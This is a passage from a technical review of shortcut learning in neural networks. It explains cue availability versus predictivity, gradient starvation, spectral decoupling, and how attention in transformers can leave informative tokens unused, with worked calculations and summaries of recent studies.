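All the cues in these datasets were perfectly reliable, so simplicity only determined which of several equally reliable cues a model used. On real data, the cue that is easiest to learn is often less reliable than the others. Katherine Hermann and co-authors therefore distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). Shah and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Hermann and Andrew Lampinen as finding that training can increase reliance on task-relevant features that are already partly decodable from an untrained network. This suggests that researchers could estimate a cue's availability before training by fitting a probe to the untrained network.

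Another possible estimate of a cue's availability is the share of the variation between inputs that it accounts for. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* measured this on a version of Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colour. The task is to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the colour matches the correct class in 90% of the images. Colour accounted for 25.4% of the variation between images and the digit class for 16.6%, so colour was the more available cue by this estimate, although it was less predictive than the digit. The network learned colour quickly at the start of training, and the digit became dominant only later.

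Shah and colleagues tested a sharper conflict between the two properties. In 10% of the examples, they replaced the simple cue with an uninformative value close to zero, which limited the accuracy achievable from that cue to 95%. The other cues, with seven bands each, were still perfectly reliable. Networks with one or two hidden layers reached only 94–95% accuracy on new examples, and fell to about 50% when the researchers randomised the simple cue. The networks had therefore learned the simple cue even though the others were more reliable. Trying different learning rates, batch sizes and values of two other training settings didn't change this.

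The networks' accuracy on the training examples was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is higher than the simple cue alone allows. Since their accuracy on new examples stayed at about 95%, they must have memorised most of the training examples that the cue doesn't classify correctly, instead of learning the bands. Steinmann and colleagues raised this possibility for large networks.

### How fast the core feature emerges

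It is hard to tell from a single measurement after training whether a network ignores a cue or just learns it later. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tracked learning throughout training, using data where they could adjust both the complexity of a shortcut and the strength of its correlation with the label. Their inputs are rows of +1s and −1s. In one version, each feature is a parity, the product of a particular set of entries. A parity over ten entries is much harder to learn than one over four, because the product can't be predicted better than chance until all ten are known. The core feature always equals the label. The shortcut uses fewer entries, none of them shared with the core feature, and agrees with the label with probability *p*, so it is useless at *p* = 0.5 and perfectly predictive at *p* = 1.

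The researchers trained a network with 100 hidden units on a continuous stream of new examples, so that it couldn't memorise them, and measured how long it took to learn the core feature. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning. The correlation had little effect until it reached a certain strength, when the delay increased abruptly. When the researchers limited the amount of data, networks that learned the core feature more slowly also tended to perform worse overall.

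Their analysis of the first training step shows how predictivity and availability trade off. The initial learning signal for the entries of a parity over *k* entries contains a factor *g*(*k*) that shrinks very quickly as *k* grows. The signal is (*p* − ½)·*g*(*s*) for a shortcut over *s* entries and ½·*g*(*c*) for a core feature over *c* entries. The shortcut therefore starts with the stronger signal if

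*p* > ½·(1 + *g*(*c*)/*g*(*s*)).

If the shortcut is much simpler than the core feature, *g*(*c*)/*g*(*s*) is close to zero, and a correlation only slightly better than chance is enough for the model to learn the shortcut first. If the two are almost equally complex, the shortcut has to be highly reliable. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this condition is one reason the delay begins so abruptly.

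A network doesn't always learn the shortcut first. When the researchers used staircase features, which a network can learn in stages because the simpler parts help it learn the more complex ones, the network learned both features at the same time. This matters for a popular family of methods for reducing shortcut learning, which assume that a briefly trained network has learned only the shortcut. They use that network's behaviour to identify the examples where the shortcut fails, then give those examples more weight in a second round of training. Two such methods found the right examples in the parity data. On the staircase data and a harder image dataset, the overlap between the examples they selected and the correct ones stayed below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and giving the selected examples more weight didn't improve worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model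 does worst.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation could explain why a network would stop before it had learned the other cues, which a head start doesn't explain. Once one cue already fits the training examples, the learning signal for the remaining cues becomes very weak. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) described and named this effect.

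The effect follows from the standard loss function. In a task with two classes, let *y* be the label (+1 or −1) and *f* the network's score. The margin *m* = *y*·*f* is positive if the answer is correct, and grows with the network's confidence in it. The cross-entropy loss for one example, also called the logistic loss, is

*L*(*m*) = log(1 + exp(−*m*)),

and its derivative is

d*L*/d*m* = −1/(1 + exp(*m*)).

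By the chain rule, the amount by which an example changes any weight *w* is proportional to

1/(1 + exp(*m*)) × d*m*/d*w*.

The second term depends on the weight, but the first is the same for every weight in the network. The first term depends only on the total margin, whichever cue produced it, and falls from 0.5 when the margin is zero to about 0.007 when the margin is 5. If the background of a photograph already gives a large margin, the photograph hardly changes the weights that respond to the bird.

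A linear classifier with two cues shows how strong this effect can be. Its score is *f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with no constant term, and both cues always agree with the label: *x*₁ = 4*y* and *x*₂ = *y*. The margin is 4*w*₁ + *w*₂. Both weights start at zero, and each step of gradient descent changes *w*₁ four times as much as *w*₂ because *x*₁ is four times as large. Since *w*₁ is also multiplied by 4 in the margin, the large cue always contributes 16 times as much to the margin as the small cue.

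When the margin reaches 6.8, the large cue contributes 6.4 and the small one 0.4. The classifier is 99.9% confident, and the factor 1/(1 + exp(*m*)) has fallen to about 0.001, so learning has almost stopped. If we remove the large cue, the margin drops to 0.4 and confidence to about 60%. The answers are still correct, but if the large cue were present and pointed to the wrong answer, the classifier would always answer incorrectly.

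Part of this imbalance comes from the sizes of the cues, not from starvation. Training the same classifier on the small cue alone for the same length of time separates the two effects. If time is the number of steps multiplied by a small learning rate, the original training takes about 53 units. After 53 units without the large cue, the small cue's contribution would be 3.9 instead of 0.4, and the classifier would be 98% confident. The large cue therefore prevented most of this learning. Further training on both cues would eventually make up for it, but for the small cue alone to give 90% confidence, the total margin would have to exceed 37, which would take about 18 trillion times as long as the training so far.

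In psychology, the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 explains blocking in animals in a similar way. In the model, the strength of each signal changes in proportion to the difference between the actual reward and the reward that all the signals together predict. If a light already fully predicts food, that difference is zero, so the animal learns nothing about a second signal presented with the light.

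Tachet des Combes and colleagues studied cues that differ in frequency but not in size. One cue appears in every example of a class and another in only a fraction *q* of them. Neither appears in the other class, so both are perfectly informative when present. They showed, under some assumptions about the starting weights, that the margin from the rare cue alone is at most *q* times the margin from the frequent one. If *q* is 0.1 and the network is 99.99% confident given only the frequent cue, it is at most 72% confident given only the rare one. If *q* is 0.01, the limit is 52%.

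They also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening all the dog pictures and darkening all the cat pictures. The network classified new pictures with the same alteration perfectly, but scored 43.2% on unaltered ones. They attribute this to frequency, because every picture had been brightened or darkened, while details such as whiskers are much less common. But brightness is also a large and simple cue, so the experiment can't separate frequency from availability. The network may still have learned something about the animals. Ordinary photographs also vary in brightness, so a strong response to brightness could have outweighed a weak response to the animal.

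### A small shift in the data

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) demonstrated the effect by training a network with 500 hidden units to tell apart two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. It classified the training points with high confidence, although its boundary ran very close to some of them.

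The gradient factor explains why such a small shift matters. Before the shift, the horizontal coordinate alone leaves some points with a low or negative margin, and these points keep producing a strong learning signal. After the shift, the horizontal coordinate can eventually give every point a large margin, so no signal remains for the network to learn about the vertical coordinate. Training for longer, changing the optimisation algorithm and changing the network architecture all failed to produce a curved boundary. Three common regularisers, which are changes to training meant to prevent overfitting, also failed: weight decay, which penalises large weights; dropout, which randomly switches off units; and batch normalisation, which rescales activations.

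The researchers also formally defined starvation: one feature starves another if strengthening it in the training data reduces the network's response to the other at the end of training. They proved that this happens in a simplified setting where two features of unequal strength occur together in some examples. The proof assumes cross-entropy loss with weight decay and a network so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its weights. The result applies to the optimum that training approaches, so in this setting the network's response to the weaker feature would stay reduced however long training continued on the same data.

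Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation may protect a network from overfitting if the dominant feature also works on new data, because the network doesn't learn weaker features that happen to fit the training examples.

### When the winning cue stops working

Starvation lasts only while the dominant cue fits the data. Suppose the linear classifier has reached a margin of 6.8, and we then make the large cue +4 or −4 at random, regardless of the label. In half of the examples, the cue still agrees with the label and the margin remains 6.8. In the other half, it points the wrong way and the margin is 0.4 − 6.4 = −6. The gradient factor for these examples is close to 1, so they now account for almost the entire update. They reduce the weight on the large cue and increase the weight on the small cue, which now grows about 450 times as fast as it did just before the change.

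The classifier gets every example right again within one unit of training time, and after about nine units the small cue alone gives 90% confidence. The original training took 53 units. The recovery doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because the loss of a linear classifier is convex, so it has no separate valleys where gradient descent could get stuck. On the new data, the loss is lowest with no weight on the large cue and an ever larger weight on the small one, and gradient descent moves towards that solution from any starting point.

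Lasting neglect therefore needs a further cause. The simplest is that the training data never contain examples in which the dominant cue fails. Another is that the network memorises such examples, which removes their learning signal before it has learned the core feature. Networks with hidden layers can also fail to learn a cue in ways that a linear classifier can't. A ReLU unit that is inactive on every training example receives no gradient, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that some starting weights leave a unit permanently in this state. Qiu and colleagues derive a condition under which units that have learned the shortcut no longer receive any signal about the core feature, and note that a small network might then have too few units left to learn it. In a transformer, attention may be another obstacle, because it affects how much learning signal reaches each part of the input.

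### How much signal the exceptions provide

Most shortcuts fail in at least some training examples, and the same gradient factor determines how much these exceptions help. Suppose that a shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction *p* of the examples and that the network has learned to trust it exactly as much as it should. The best score from the shortcut alone is then log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) in favour of the class it indicates. The gradient factor is 1 − *p* when the shortcut is right and *p* when it is wrong, so the average is

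*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

Without a shortcut, the margin would start at zero and the factor would be ½. The shortcut therefore reduces the signal for the core feature to 4*p*(1 − *p*) of its original strength, the result Qiu and colleagues obtain.

| How often the shortcut agrees with the label | Signal left for the core feature |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
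| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

In the earlier waterbird example, the background matches the bird in 95% of the pictures, so the network would at first learn about birds at about a fifth of the normal speed. If the background matched in 99%, that would fall to about a twenty-fifth. Only a perfect shortcut removes the signal completely. This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks didn't use complex cues at all when a simple one was always right.

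An imperfect shortcut should then only delay learning of the core feature, as Qiu and colleagues observed. Their network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time. This is the clearest evidence that networks don't always ignore complex cues when a simpler one is present. It also seems to contradict the noisy-cue experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which the simple cue supported only 95% accuracy and the networks still didn't use the others. The most likely reason for the difference is that the networks in the noisy-cue experiment saw the same examples repeatedly and could memorise those where the simple cue was wrong, whereas the parity network kept receiving new examples. The cues also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test, such as repeating the noisy-cue experiment with unlimited new data.

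The network kept the shortcut after learning the core feature. When the correlation was strong, Qiu and colleagues could still decode the shortcut after long training, and it still influenced the network's output. A shortcut that is usually right can still reduce the loss unless the network is completely confident in the core feature. Largely separate groups of units handled the two features. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports a similar division in a network trained on Coloured MNIST, where three of the 32 units in the last hidden layer handled the digit and one handled the colour. Such a division would help explain why last-layer retraining can work, since new output weights can favour one group over the other.

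### Penalising large scores

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the score itself, so that the loss for each example becomes

log(1 + exp(−*m*)) + (λ/2)·*f*²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger margin, but this loss has a minimum at a finite one, about 3.4 if λ is 0.01. Beyond that point, the penalty pushes the score back down. A network can then no longer keep reducing its loss by increasing its reliance on the dominant cue. If that cue gives some examples a very large margin and others a small one, the network has to use something else to bring them closer together. In the simplified setting of the proof, the penalty removes the interaction through which one feature suppresses another.

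With this penalty, the network learned a curved boundary between the shifted crescents. The researchers then tried it on a harder version of Coloured MNIST. Colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images, and a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a model that used only the digits could score at most 75%. Training with ordinary cross-entropy gave 23.7% accuracy on the test images, and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0%. On the CelebA task of recognising blond hair, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

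The size of these gains depends partly on how the researchers chose the settings. For Coloured MNIST, they tuned the settings on the test conditions, both for their own method and for the methods they compared it with. They acknowledge that this usually isn't possible and that the result shows only that the penalty can influence which features a network learns. For CelebA, they used a modified penalty with four settings to tune. Someone who doesn't know which shortcut to look for would find it harder to choose good values.

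The penalty also doesn't remove the shortcut. When shown coloured images with no digit, both the ordinary network and the one trained with spectral decoupling answered according to colour. But only the ordinary network was almost certain of its answers, so a digit could change the other network's answer. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. They think it does no harm for a network to learn the arrows, as long as it also learns to play chess.

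Spectral decoupling wouldn't help the linear classifier with two cues. Each cue has the same size in every example, so the penalty limits the total margin without changing each cue's share. With λ at 0.01, the margin stops at about 3.4, of which the small cue contributes 0.2. On its own, the small cue would then give only 55% confidence, less than before. In the formal framework of Pezeshki and colleagues, two cues that always vary together count as a single feature, so there is nothing to decouple. The method can only help a model use evidence that varies at least partly independently of the dominant cue.

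### Does the batch size decide?

In 2026, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* proposed a different account, in which the cue a network learns depends on how many examples it processes at a time. The paper treats each training example as a player with two strategies. The example's gradient can mainly strengthen either the part of the network that handles the core feature or the part that handles the shortcut. The payoff is how much the example's own loss falls after an update. Examples tend to switch to the strategy with the higher payoff, though they occasionally switch at random.

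The study proves that, under certain conditions, the shortcut strategy takes over if every update uses the whole dataset (full-batch training), while the core strategy takes over if each update uses a small random batch. A plausible intuition is that strengthening the core part for one example brings little benefit while most other examples strengthen the shortcut part. A full-batch update always reflects the majority, but a small batch may by chance contain several examples that strengthen the core part, and their effects then reinforce each other.

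This adds to the starvation account, whose gradient factor describes how much each example contributes but not how grouping examples into batches might change the outcome. Grouping can matter only if the examples push the weights in different directions. In the linear classifier with two agreeing cues, they all push in the same direction, so every batch size gives the same result.

The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the network already has separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut, and that each example has exactly two strategies, which push the weights in unrelated directions. By the study's own account, its mathematical version of a batch doesn't correspond exactly to a batch in real training. The proof also uses squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy, so the results don't carry over directly to the networks that Pezeshki and colleagues analysed. Starvation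 can still occur with squared error, because the training signal is proportional to the remaining error, as in the Rescorla–Wagner model, and disappears once one cue fits the label exactly.

The study's experiment supports only a weak form of the claim. On Coloured MNIST with a little added noise, full-batch training produced a network whose gradients grouped the images mainly by colour, while training in batches of 128 produced one whose gradients grouped them mainly by digit. But the two networks scored 97.1% and 98.1%, respectively, on new images from the same source. Using colour alone would score 90%, because the colour is wrong in a tenth of the images. Even if all of the full-batch network's errors were on images with the wrong colour, it still classified about 71% of those correctly, so it had evidently learned a good deal about the digits.

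Small batches don't guarantee that a network will learn the core feature. Shah and colleagues included batch size in their search for better training settings, and their networks still relied on the noisy simple cue.

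## How does attention keep an informative input unused?

Gradient starvation reduces the learning signal for the whole network once one cue fits the training examples. In a transformer, attention can reduce it further for particular parts of the input. Transformers divide their input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and attention gives each token a weight that determines how much it contributes to what later layers receive. This weight also affects how much the network learns from the token, so a token that contributes little at first may continue to do so.

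### What an attention head computes

Suppose a transformer has to classify a photograph of a duck on a pond, which it divides into 100 patches. Each of its layers contains one or more attention heads, which work in parallel. A head multiplies the activations of each patch *i* by two learned matrices to produce a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ, both lists of numbers. A third matrix produces a query *q* from the position where the network collects information for its answer. The patch's score is the dot product of its key with the query, divided by a constant:

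*s*ᵢ = *q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*,

where *d* is the length of the list. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

*a*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).

The head's output is the weighted average of the values,

*o* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ,

and later layers compute the answer from it. The scores therefore determine where the head gets its information, and the values determine what information it passes on.

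A patch contributes *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ to the output, so a large value can make up for a small weight. This is one reason attention maps can be a poor guide to which patches an answer depends on. A large weight also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because later layers may not use what the head passes on.

### The learning signal for one token

Let *L* be the loss and *g* its gradient with respect to the output *o*, so that moving *o* a little in the direction of *g* raises the loss. Since *o* contains the term *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, the effect of a weight on the loss is

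∂*L*/∂*a*ⱼ = *g*·*v*ⱼ.

The weights always add up to 1, so raising one score takes weight away from all the other tokens:

∂*a*ᵢ/∂*s*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ(1 − *a*ᵢ), and ∂*a*ⱼ/∂*s*ᵢ = −*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ for every other token *j*.

The chain rule combines these effects into

∂*L*/∂*s*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ *g*·*v*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *g*·*v*ⱼ = *a*ᵢ *g*·(*v*ᵢ − *o*).

Gradient descent raises a token's attention score if shifting the output towards that token's value would reduce the loss, and lowers the score if the shift would increase the loss. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive this rule for a head trained with cross-entropy. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) derives an equivalent rule and compares it with reinforcement learning, where an action becomes more likely if it earns a higher reward than the average action. *Gradient Descent as Implicit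 EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) notes that the rule holds for any softmax module.

Because of the factor *a*ᵢ, a token with little weight receives little signal to increase it. Because of the other factor, *g*·(*v*ᵢ − *o*), a token gains weight only if its value is more useful than the current average. An informative token's value may not be more useful yet, because the network also has to learn the matrix that produces the values.

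A head with four patches illustrates this. Let each value be a single number that pushes the network towards the correct answer, "waterbird", and let *g* be −1. The network already gives a patch of water a value of 1, while the other three patches, including one that shows the duck's bill, still have values of 0. With equal weights of 0.25, the output is 0.25. Training then raises the water patch's score in proportion to 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, and lowers each of the other scores in proportion to 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. The head therefore learns to attend less to the bill, even though the bill is informative.

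A low weight also makes it harder for the value to become useful, because for a single query the gradient for a token's value is *a*ᵢ*g*, which is scaled by the same weight. Agarwal and colleagues describe the resulting feedback loop: a token with a helpful value gains weight, the larger weight gives its value more training, and the improved value increases the weight further. A token that starts with an unhelpful value gets neither the larger weight nor the extra training. In practice, the loop is weaker because one matrix produces the values of all tokens. If the network learns about bills from photographs where they have more weight, it can apply this knowledge to photographs where they have less.

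### When one token has most of the weight

Before training, the 100 patches have roughly equal weights of 0.01. If the head then learns to attend to one patch of water, that patch's weight might rise to 0.95, which requires a score only about 7.5 higher than the others. The other 99 patches share 0.05, or about 0.0005 each. The signal to attend to the duck's bill is then about 20 times weaker than at the start, for the same *g* and the same difference in values.

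The error also shrinks. If the water gives the correct answer a margin of 5, the gradient factor behind starvation falls from 0.5 to about 0.007, which makes *g* about 75 times smaller. Together, the two effects make the signal roughly 1,500 times weaker.

When the shortcut fails, as in a photograph of a sparrow in front of a lake, the error is immediately large again because the water points to the wrong answer. But the patch that shows the sparrow still has an attention weight of about 0.0005. Attention can therefore delay recovery in a way that the linear classifier in the previous section does not.

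The delay can be short. The gradients for all the scores add up to zero, because the weighted average of the values is *o*. So if the water patch pushes the output in the wrong direction, its score falls by as much as the other 99 scores rise in total, and the weight spreads out over the picture again before it can concentrate on the bird. A head is harder to correct when it puts almost all of its weight on one token, because the gradient for that token's score is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). This factor is 0.0475 for a weight of 0.95 but only 0.0001 for a weight of 0.9999, so a head with the larger weight hardly changes even when it is wrong.

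These calculations treat the scores as if they could change independently. In a real head, the scores all depend on the same query and key matrices, so an update for one patch also shifts the scores of others. Another head in the same layer may give the bird more weight.

However, attention weights tend to become concentrated on a few tokens. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that the softmax function itself can drive training towards this outcome. The favoured tokens need not be informative. In an attention sink, for example, the largest weight goes to one particular token, often a punctuation mark or the marker at the start of a text.

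### Attention can lag behind the output layer

Most experiments on how attention develops use small transformers and synthetic tasks with no competing shortcut. These experiments help explain why attention develops slowly, but a model that starts to use a token late in one of them is learning normally and needs no remedy.

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, chose a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. A model receives a sequence of symbols, which can be any length, and has to decide whether it contains one particular symbol. It must learn which symbol that is from labelled examples. The model has one attention head and a single output weight for each symbol, which combines the roles of the value and the final layer.

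If all the output weights start at zero, every symbol has the same value. The output *o* also equals that value, so *g*·(*v*ᵢ − *o*) is zero and no attention score changes. Training still changes the output weights, because the target symbol occurs only in positive examples. Once the target's output weight differs from the others, training can increase attention to it. In a run with 50 symbols, attention began to favour the target noticeably at step 31 and had almost finished shifting by step 127.

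To test whether this order matters, the researchers trained the attention scores and the output weights separately. One schedule took a single large step on the attention scores and then trained the output weights. Another took one step on the output weights, then one on the attention scores, and then trained the output weights further. The researchers compared these schedules with ordinary joint training on six tasks, five of them scored by accuracy, and averaged the results over 50 runs, all from random starting weights.

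| Task | Joint training | Attention, then output | Output, attention, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sequence contain the target symbol? | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Does it contain at least one of two targets? | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Does it contain both targets? | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Does it switch between two letters an even number of times? | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Which symbol comes next, given earlier pairs in the sequence? | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

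In the sixth task, the model has to predict a number from one informative position among ten. The test loss was 0.43 when attention was trained first, but 0.01 when the output weights were trained first or both were trained together. For the single-symbol task, Han and Ghoshdastidar also proved that if the head starts with equal weights on all positions and takes its one attention step first, there is always some target symbol that the model cannot learn accurately, however the output weights are trained afterward.

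The task with two required targets is an exception, because training only the attention scores reached 0.94, about as good as the three-step schedule. The model for this task had four heads, and the researchers suggest that the random output weights of some heads already favoured one of the targets, so the attention in those heads received a useful signal from the start. If that is right, the order of learning should matter less in models with many heads. The task with two letters also differs somewhat, because the output weights led only briefly in joint training and attention finished first.

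The experiment also shows that accuracy can be weak evidence of learned attention, because a model can do much better than guessing without learning to attend to the target symbol. On the single-symbol task, where guessing would score 0.50, a model reached 0.86 by training only its output weights while its attention scores stayed at their random starting values.

*Focus and Dilution* (2026) describes a similar order in a mathematical analysis of attention. The weights outside the attention scores settle into a simple pattern first. Attention then shifts towards the most frequent tokens, which puts rare but informative tokens at a further disadvantage.

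### Early training in real language models

The same delay appears in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) analysed 19 snapshots of each of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. They measured the average attention from each token type (an entry in the model's vocabulary, such as "October") to each other type.

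This average pattern barely changed through step 128, or about 270 million tokens, while the models' loss fell steeply. Adler and colleagues conclude that the early learning took place in the values, the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input) and the layers between the attention heads.

They also tested whether the models relied on anything beyond the average pattern. For the 1,000 most common token types, which account for about 65% of positions in the text, they replaced each head's output with a prediction based on the averages, which used which tokens were present but not their order. Up to about step 100, this changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat, the unit of cross-entropy, although the loss had by then fallen by more than three nats. From about step 128, the replacement began to increase the loss. This increase began after the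 same amount of training text in all three models, although the largest was 75 times the size of the smallest.

At the start of training, a typical head's attention varied across token types by a factor of only about 1.5, as expected from random weights. By the end, it varied by a factor of more than 20. Early in training, the models therefore averaged over the text almost indiscriminately. They didn't exclude any token, but they failed to use the tokens' order and context.

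This is consistent with the idea that attention needs useful values before it can move, but the study doesn't test it. The study measured averages across whole snapshots and didn't change how the models trained. It also found no sign of lasting neglect, since attention became selective soon afterwards. Snapshots of another model family, OLMo-2, suggest similar timing, though few are available from this early period.

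### What ends a loss plateau

Intervening on attention during training provides stronger evidence that models are held back by how slowly they learn where to attend. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studies tasks on which the loss barely falls for a long time, then drops suddenly. In the main task, a small transformer receives a sequence of 16 numbers and must output the sum of each neighbouring pair, with sums wrapping around to 0 at 17. The first output is a copy of the first number. During the plateau, the model gets that output right and most of the others wrong.

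Each sum in this task depends on exactly two inputs, so the correct attention pattern is known, and the researchers could measure what share of the attention went to the relevant positions. That share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. The model made much of this progress while its loss was still almost flat.

They then changed the attention directly. Multiplying the attention on the relevant positions by 10 made the model learn the task sooner, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. They also copied the embeddings and attention weights from a finished model, kept them fixed and trained the remaining layers from scratch, and the plateau disappeared. Copying the finished model's feed-forward layers (the layers that process each token separately) didn't remove the plateau, and neither did copying its embeddings together with its final output layer.

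*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) repeated the intervention on other synthetic tasks, with larger effects. On one version of a task that requires learning a linear map, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention scores towards the correct pattern, training converged in fewer than 1,000 steps. The inputs evidently contained what the model needed, and the rest of the network could quickly learn to use it once attention was directed to the right places.

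These results don't show that the factor *a*ᵢ causes the delay. Gopalani and Hu mostly used linear attention, which omits the softmax function, so their gradient for a score is *g*·*v*ᵢ, without that factor. The plateau occurred anyway. It was longer in a model with softmax attention, as expected if the factor adds to the delay, but the two kinds of attention also differ in other ways. Unhelpful values could slow learning in both. Copying the finished feed-forward layers doesn't rule this out, because the matrices that produce the values still started at random. Gopalani and Hu don't settle why attention learns slowly on these tasks.

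The intervention is hard to use as a remedy because it requires knowing in advance which tokens matter. It is more useful as a diagnosis. If a model learns the task quickly once its attention is guided to the neglected evidence, the rest of the network was not the main obstacle.

### Learning one source at a time

Real inputs often contain several useful sources of information, some more important than others. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) generated sequences in which each token depends on the previous 12. These 12 tokens form three groups of four, and in the main experiments the most recent group has the strongest effect and the most distant group the weakest. Each group adds information that the others lack, so using all three lowers the training loss.

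The researchers trained a transformer with three heads, which would ideally handle one group each. At step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the strongest group. By step 300, one had moved to the middle group, and by step 1,000 each head handled a different group. If examined only at step 60 or 300, the model would have seemed to neglect the weakest group, although it was still learning to use that group.

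Their analysis of a simplified version explains the order in a way that matches the gradient above. At the start, attention is nearly uniform and the values are close to zero, so the scores hardly move while the values begin to change. All the heads then shift their attention to the group with the strongest effect on the next token. Once a head has put all its weight on one position, it receives no signal to change its scores. The model learns to use the next source through a head that still gives a little weight to other positions, while the remaining heads do not change.

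The neglect persisted in two variations of the experiment. When every head started with exactly the same attention, the heads stayed identical and the model learned only the strongest group. Small random differences between the heads would have prevented this, and ordinary training starts with them. The second variation, which is more relevant to practice, used only 600 training sequences. The model concentrated on the two stronger groups and gave the third minimal weight, even after it had begun to fit the noise in its training data. Like the networks that memorised the exceptions to a shortcut, it fitted individual examples without learning to use the evidence it was missing. With larger datasets, it completed more of the stages.

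Yüksel and colleagues think that stopping early may help when data are scarce, because a model that uses fewer sources has less opportunity to fit noise. Whether the missing stage is a fault therefore depends on how much reliable information the weakest group would have added.

### When a shortcut competes for attention

Unlike these tasks, a small experiment in *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) pits a useful token against a shortcut. Each input is a sequence of vectors, and each vector contains a random part and a possible answer. In one vector, the random part comes from a different distribution than in the others, and the model has to find that vector and report its answer. This difference is always present, but it is hard to learn. In about half of the training examples, the vector with the correct answer also lies close to a fixed pattern, which is much easier to recognise.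 The correct answer also tends to appear near a certain position.

The researchers trained one-layer, one-head transformers with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Some models learned the reliable rule and scored above 90% on both training and test data. Others learned to look for the fixed pattern and answered 50–80% of the training examples correctly, but about 20–40% of the test examples.

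Gradient starvation can't fully explain these failures. The models still got at least a fifth of the training examples wrong, so there was plenty of error left to learn from. Govindarajan and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the length of the key vectors. The score *q*·*k*ᵢ depends on the key's length as well as its direction. If attending to a token reduces the loss, training can lengthen that token's key, which raises its score for many queries at once and leaves less weight for the other tokens. Longer keys also produce larger updates to the queries, and longer queries produce larger updates to the keys. In the failed models, the keys of the fixed-pattern tokens did grow longer during training.

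QUEST, the proposed remedy, scales every key to the same length, so a token can raise its score only through the direction of its key. Across all the settings tested, 58% of models with this change learned the reliable rule, a higher share than with standard attention. Scaling both queries and keys, as some existing methods do, almost never worked on this task, because a vector's length helped show which vector was different.

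The experiment supports the idea that attention can keep a model relying on a shortcut, but it doesn't isolate the effect of small weights on learning. QUEST still uses softmax, so its gradient contains the same factor *a*ᵢ. It removes one way a shortcut can initially gain too much weight, but more than 40% of the models still failed. Training lasted only 50 passes through the data, so some of the failed models might have found the reliable rule later.

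The change had a much smaller effect on real photographs. In a small image classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, QUEST raised accuracy from 72.6% to 73.4%. In one photograph of several macaws, a classifier with standard attention concentrated on a few of the birds. When the researchers covered those birds with noise, it attended to the remaining ones but mistook them for a spoonbill. The classifier with QUEST spread its attention more evenly and still recognised macaws. This is only one example, but it shows that attending to the right place may not be enough if the network has had little practice using the information there.

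## Is the neglected evidence missing from the model, or encoded but unused?

If a neglected cue can be decoded from the activations that feed a model's last layer, fitting a new last layer may be enough to make the model use it, and this takes minutes. Otherwise the earlier layers have to learn the cue, which takes far more computation and requires training data in which using the cue improves predictions.

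Every layer computes its activations from the input, so no layer can hold more information about an image than the pixels do. Training changes how easy that information is to extract. Saying that a model encodes evidence therefore means that the evidence can be decoded from its activations, and the reliability of that claim depends on the quality of the decoding test.

### Fitting a new last layer

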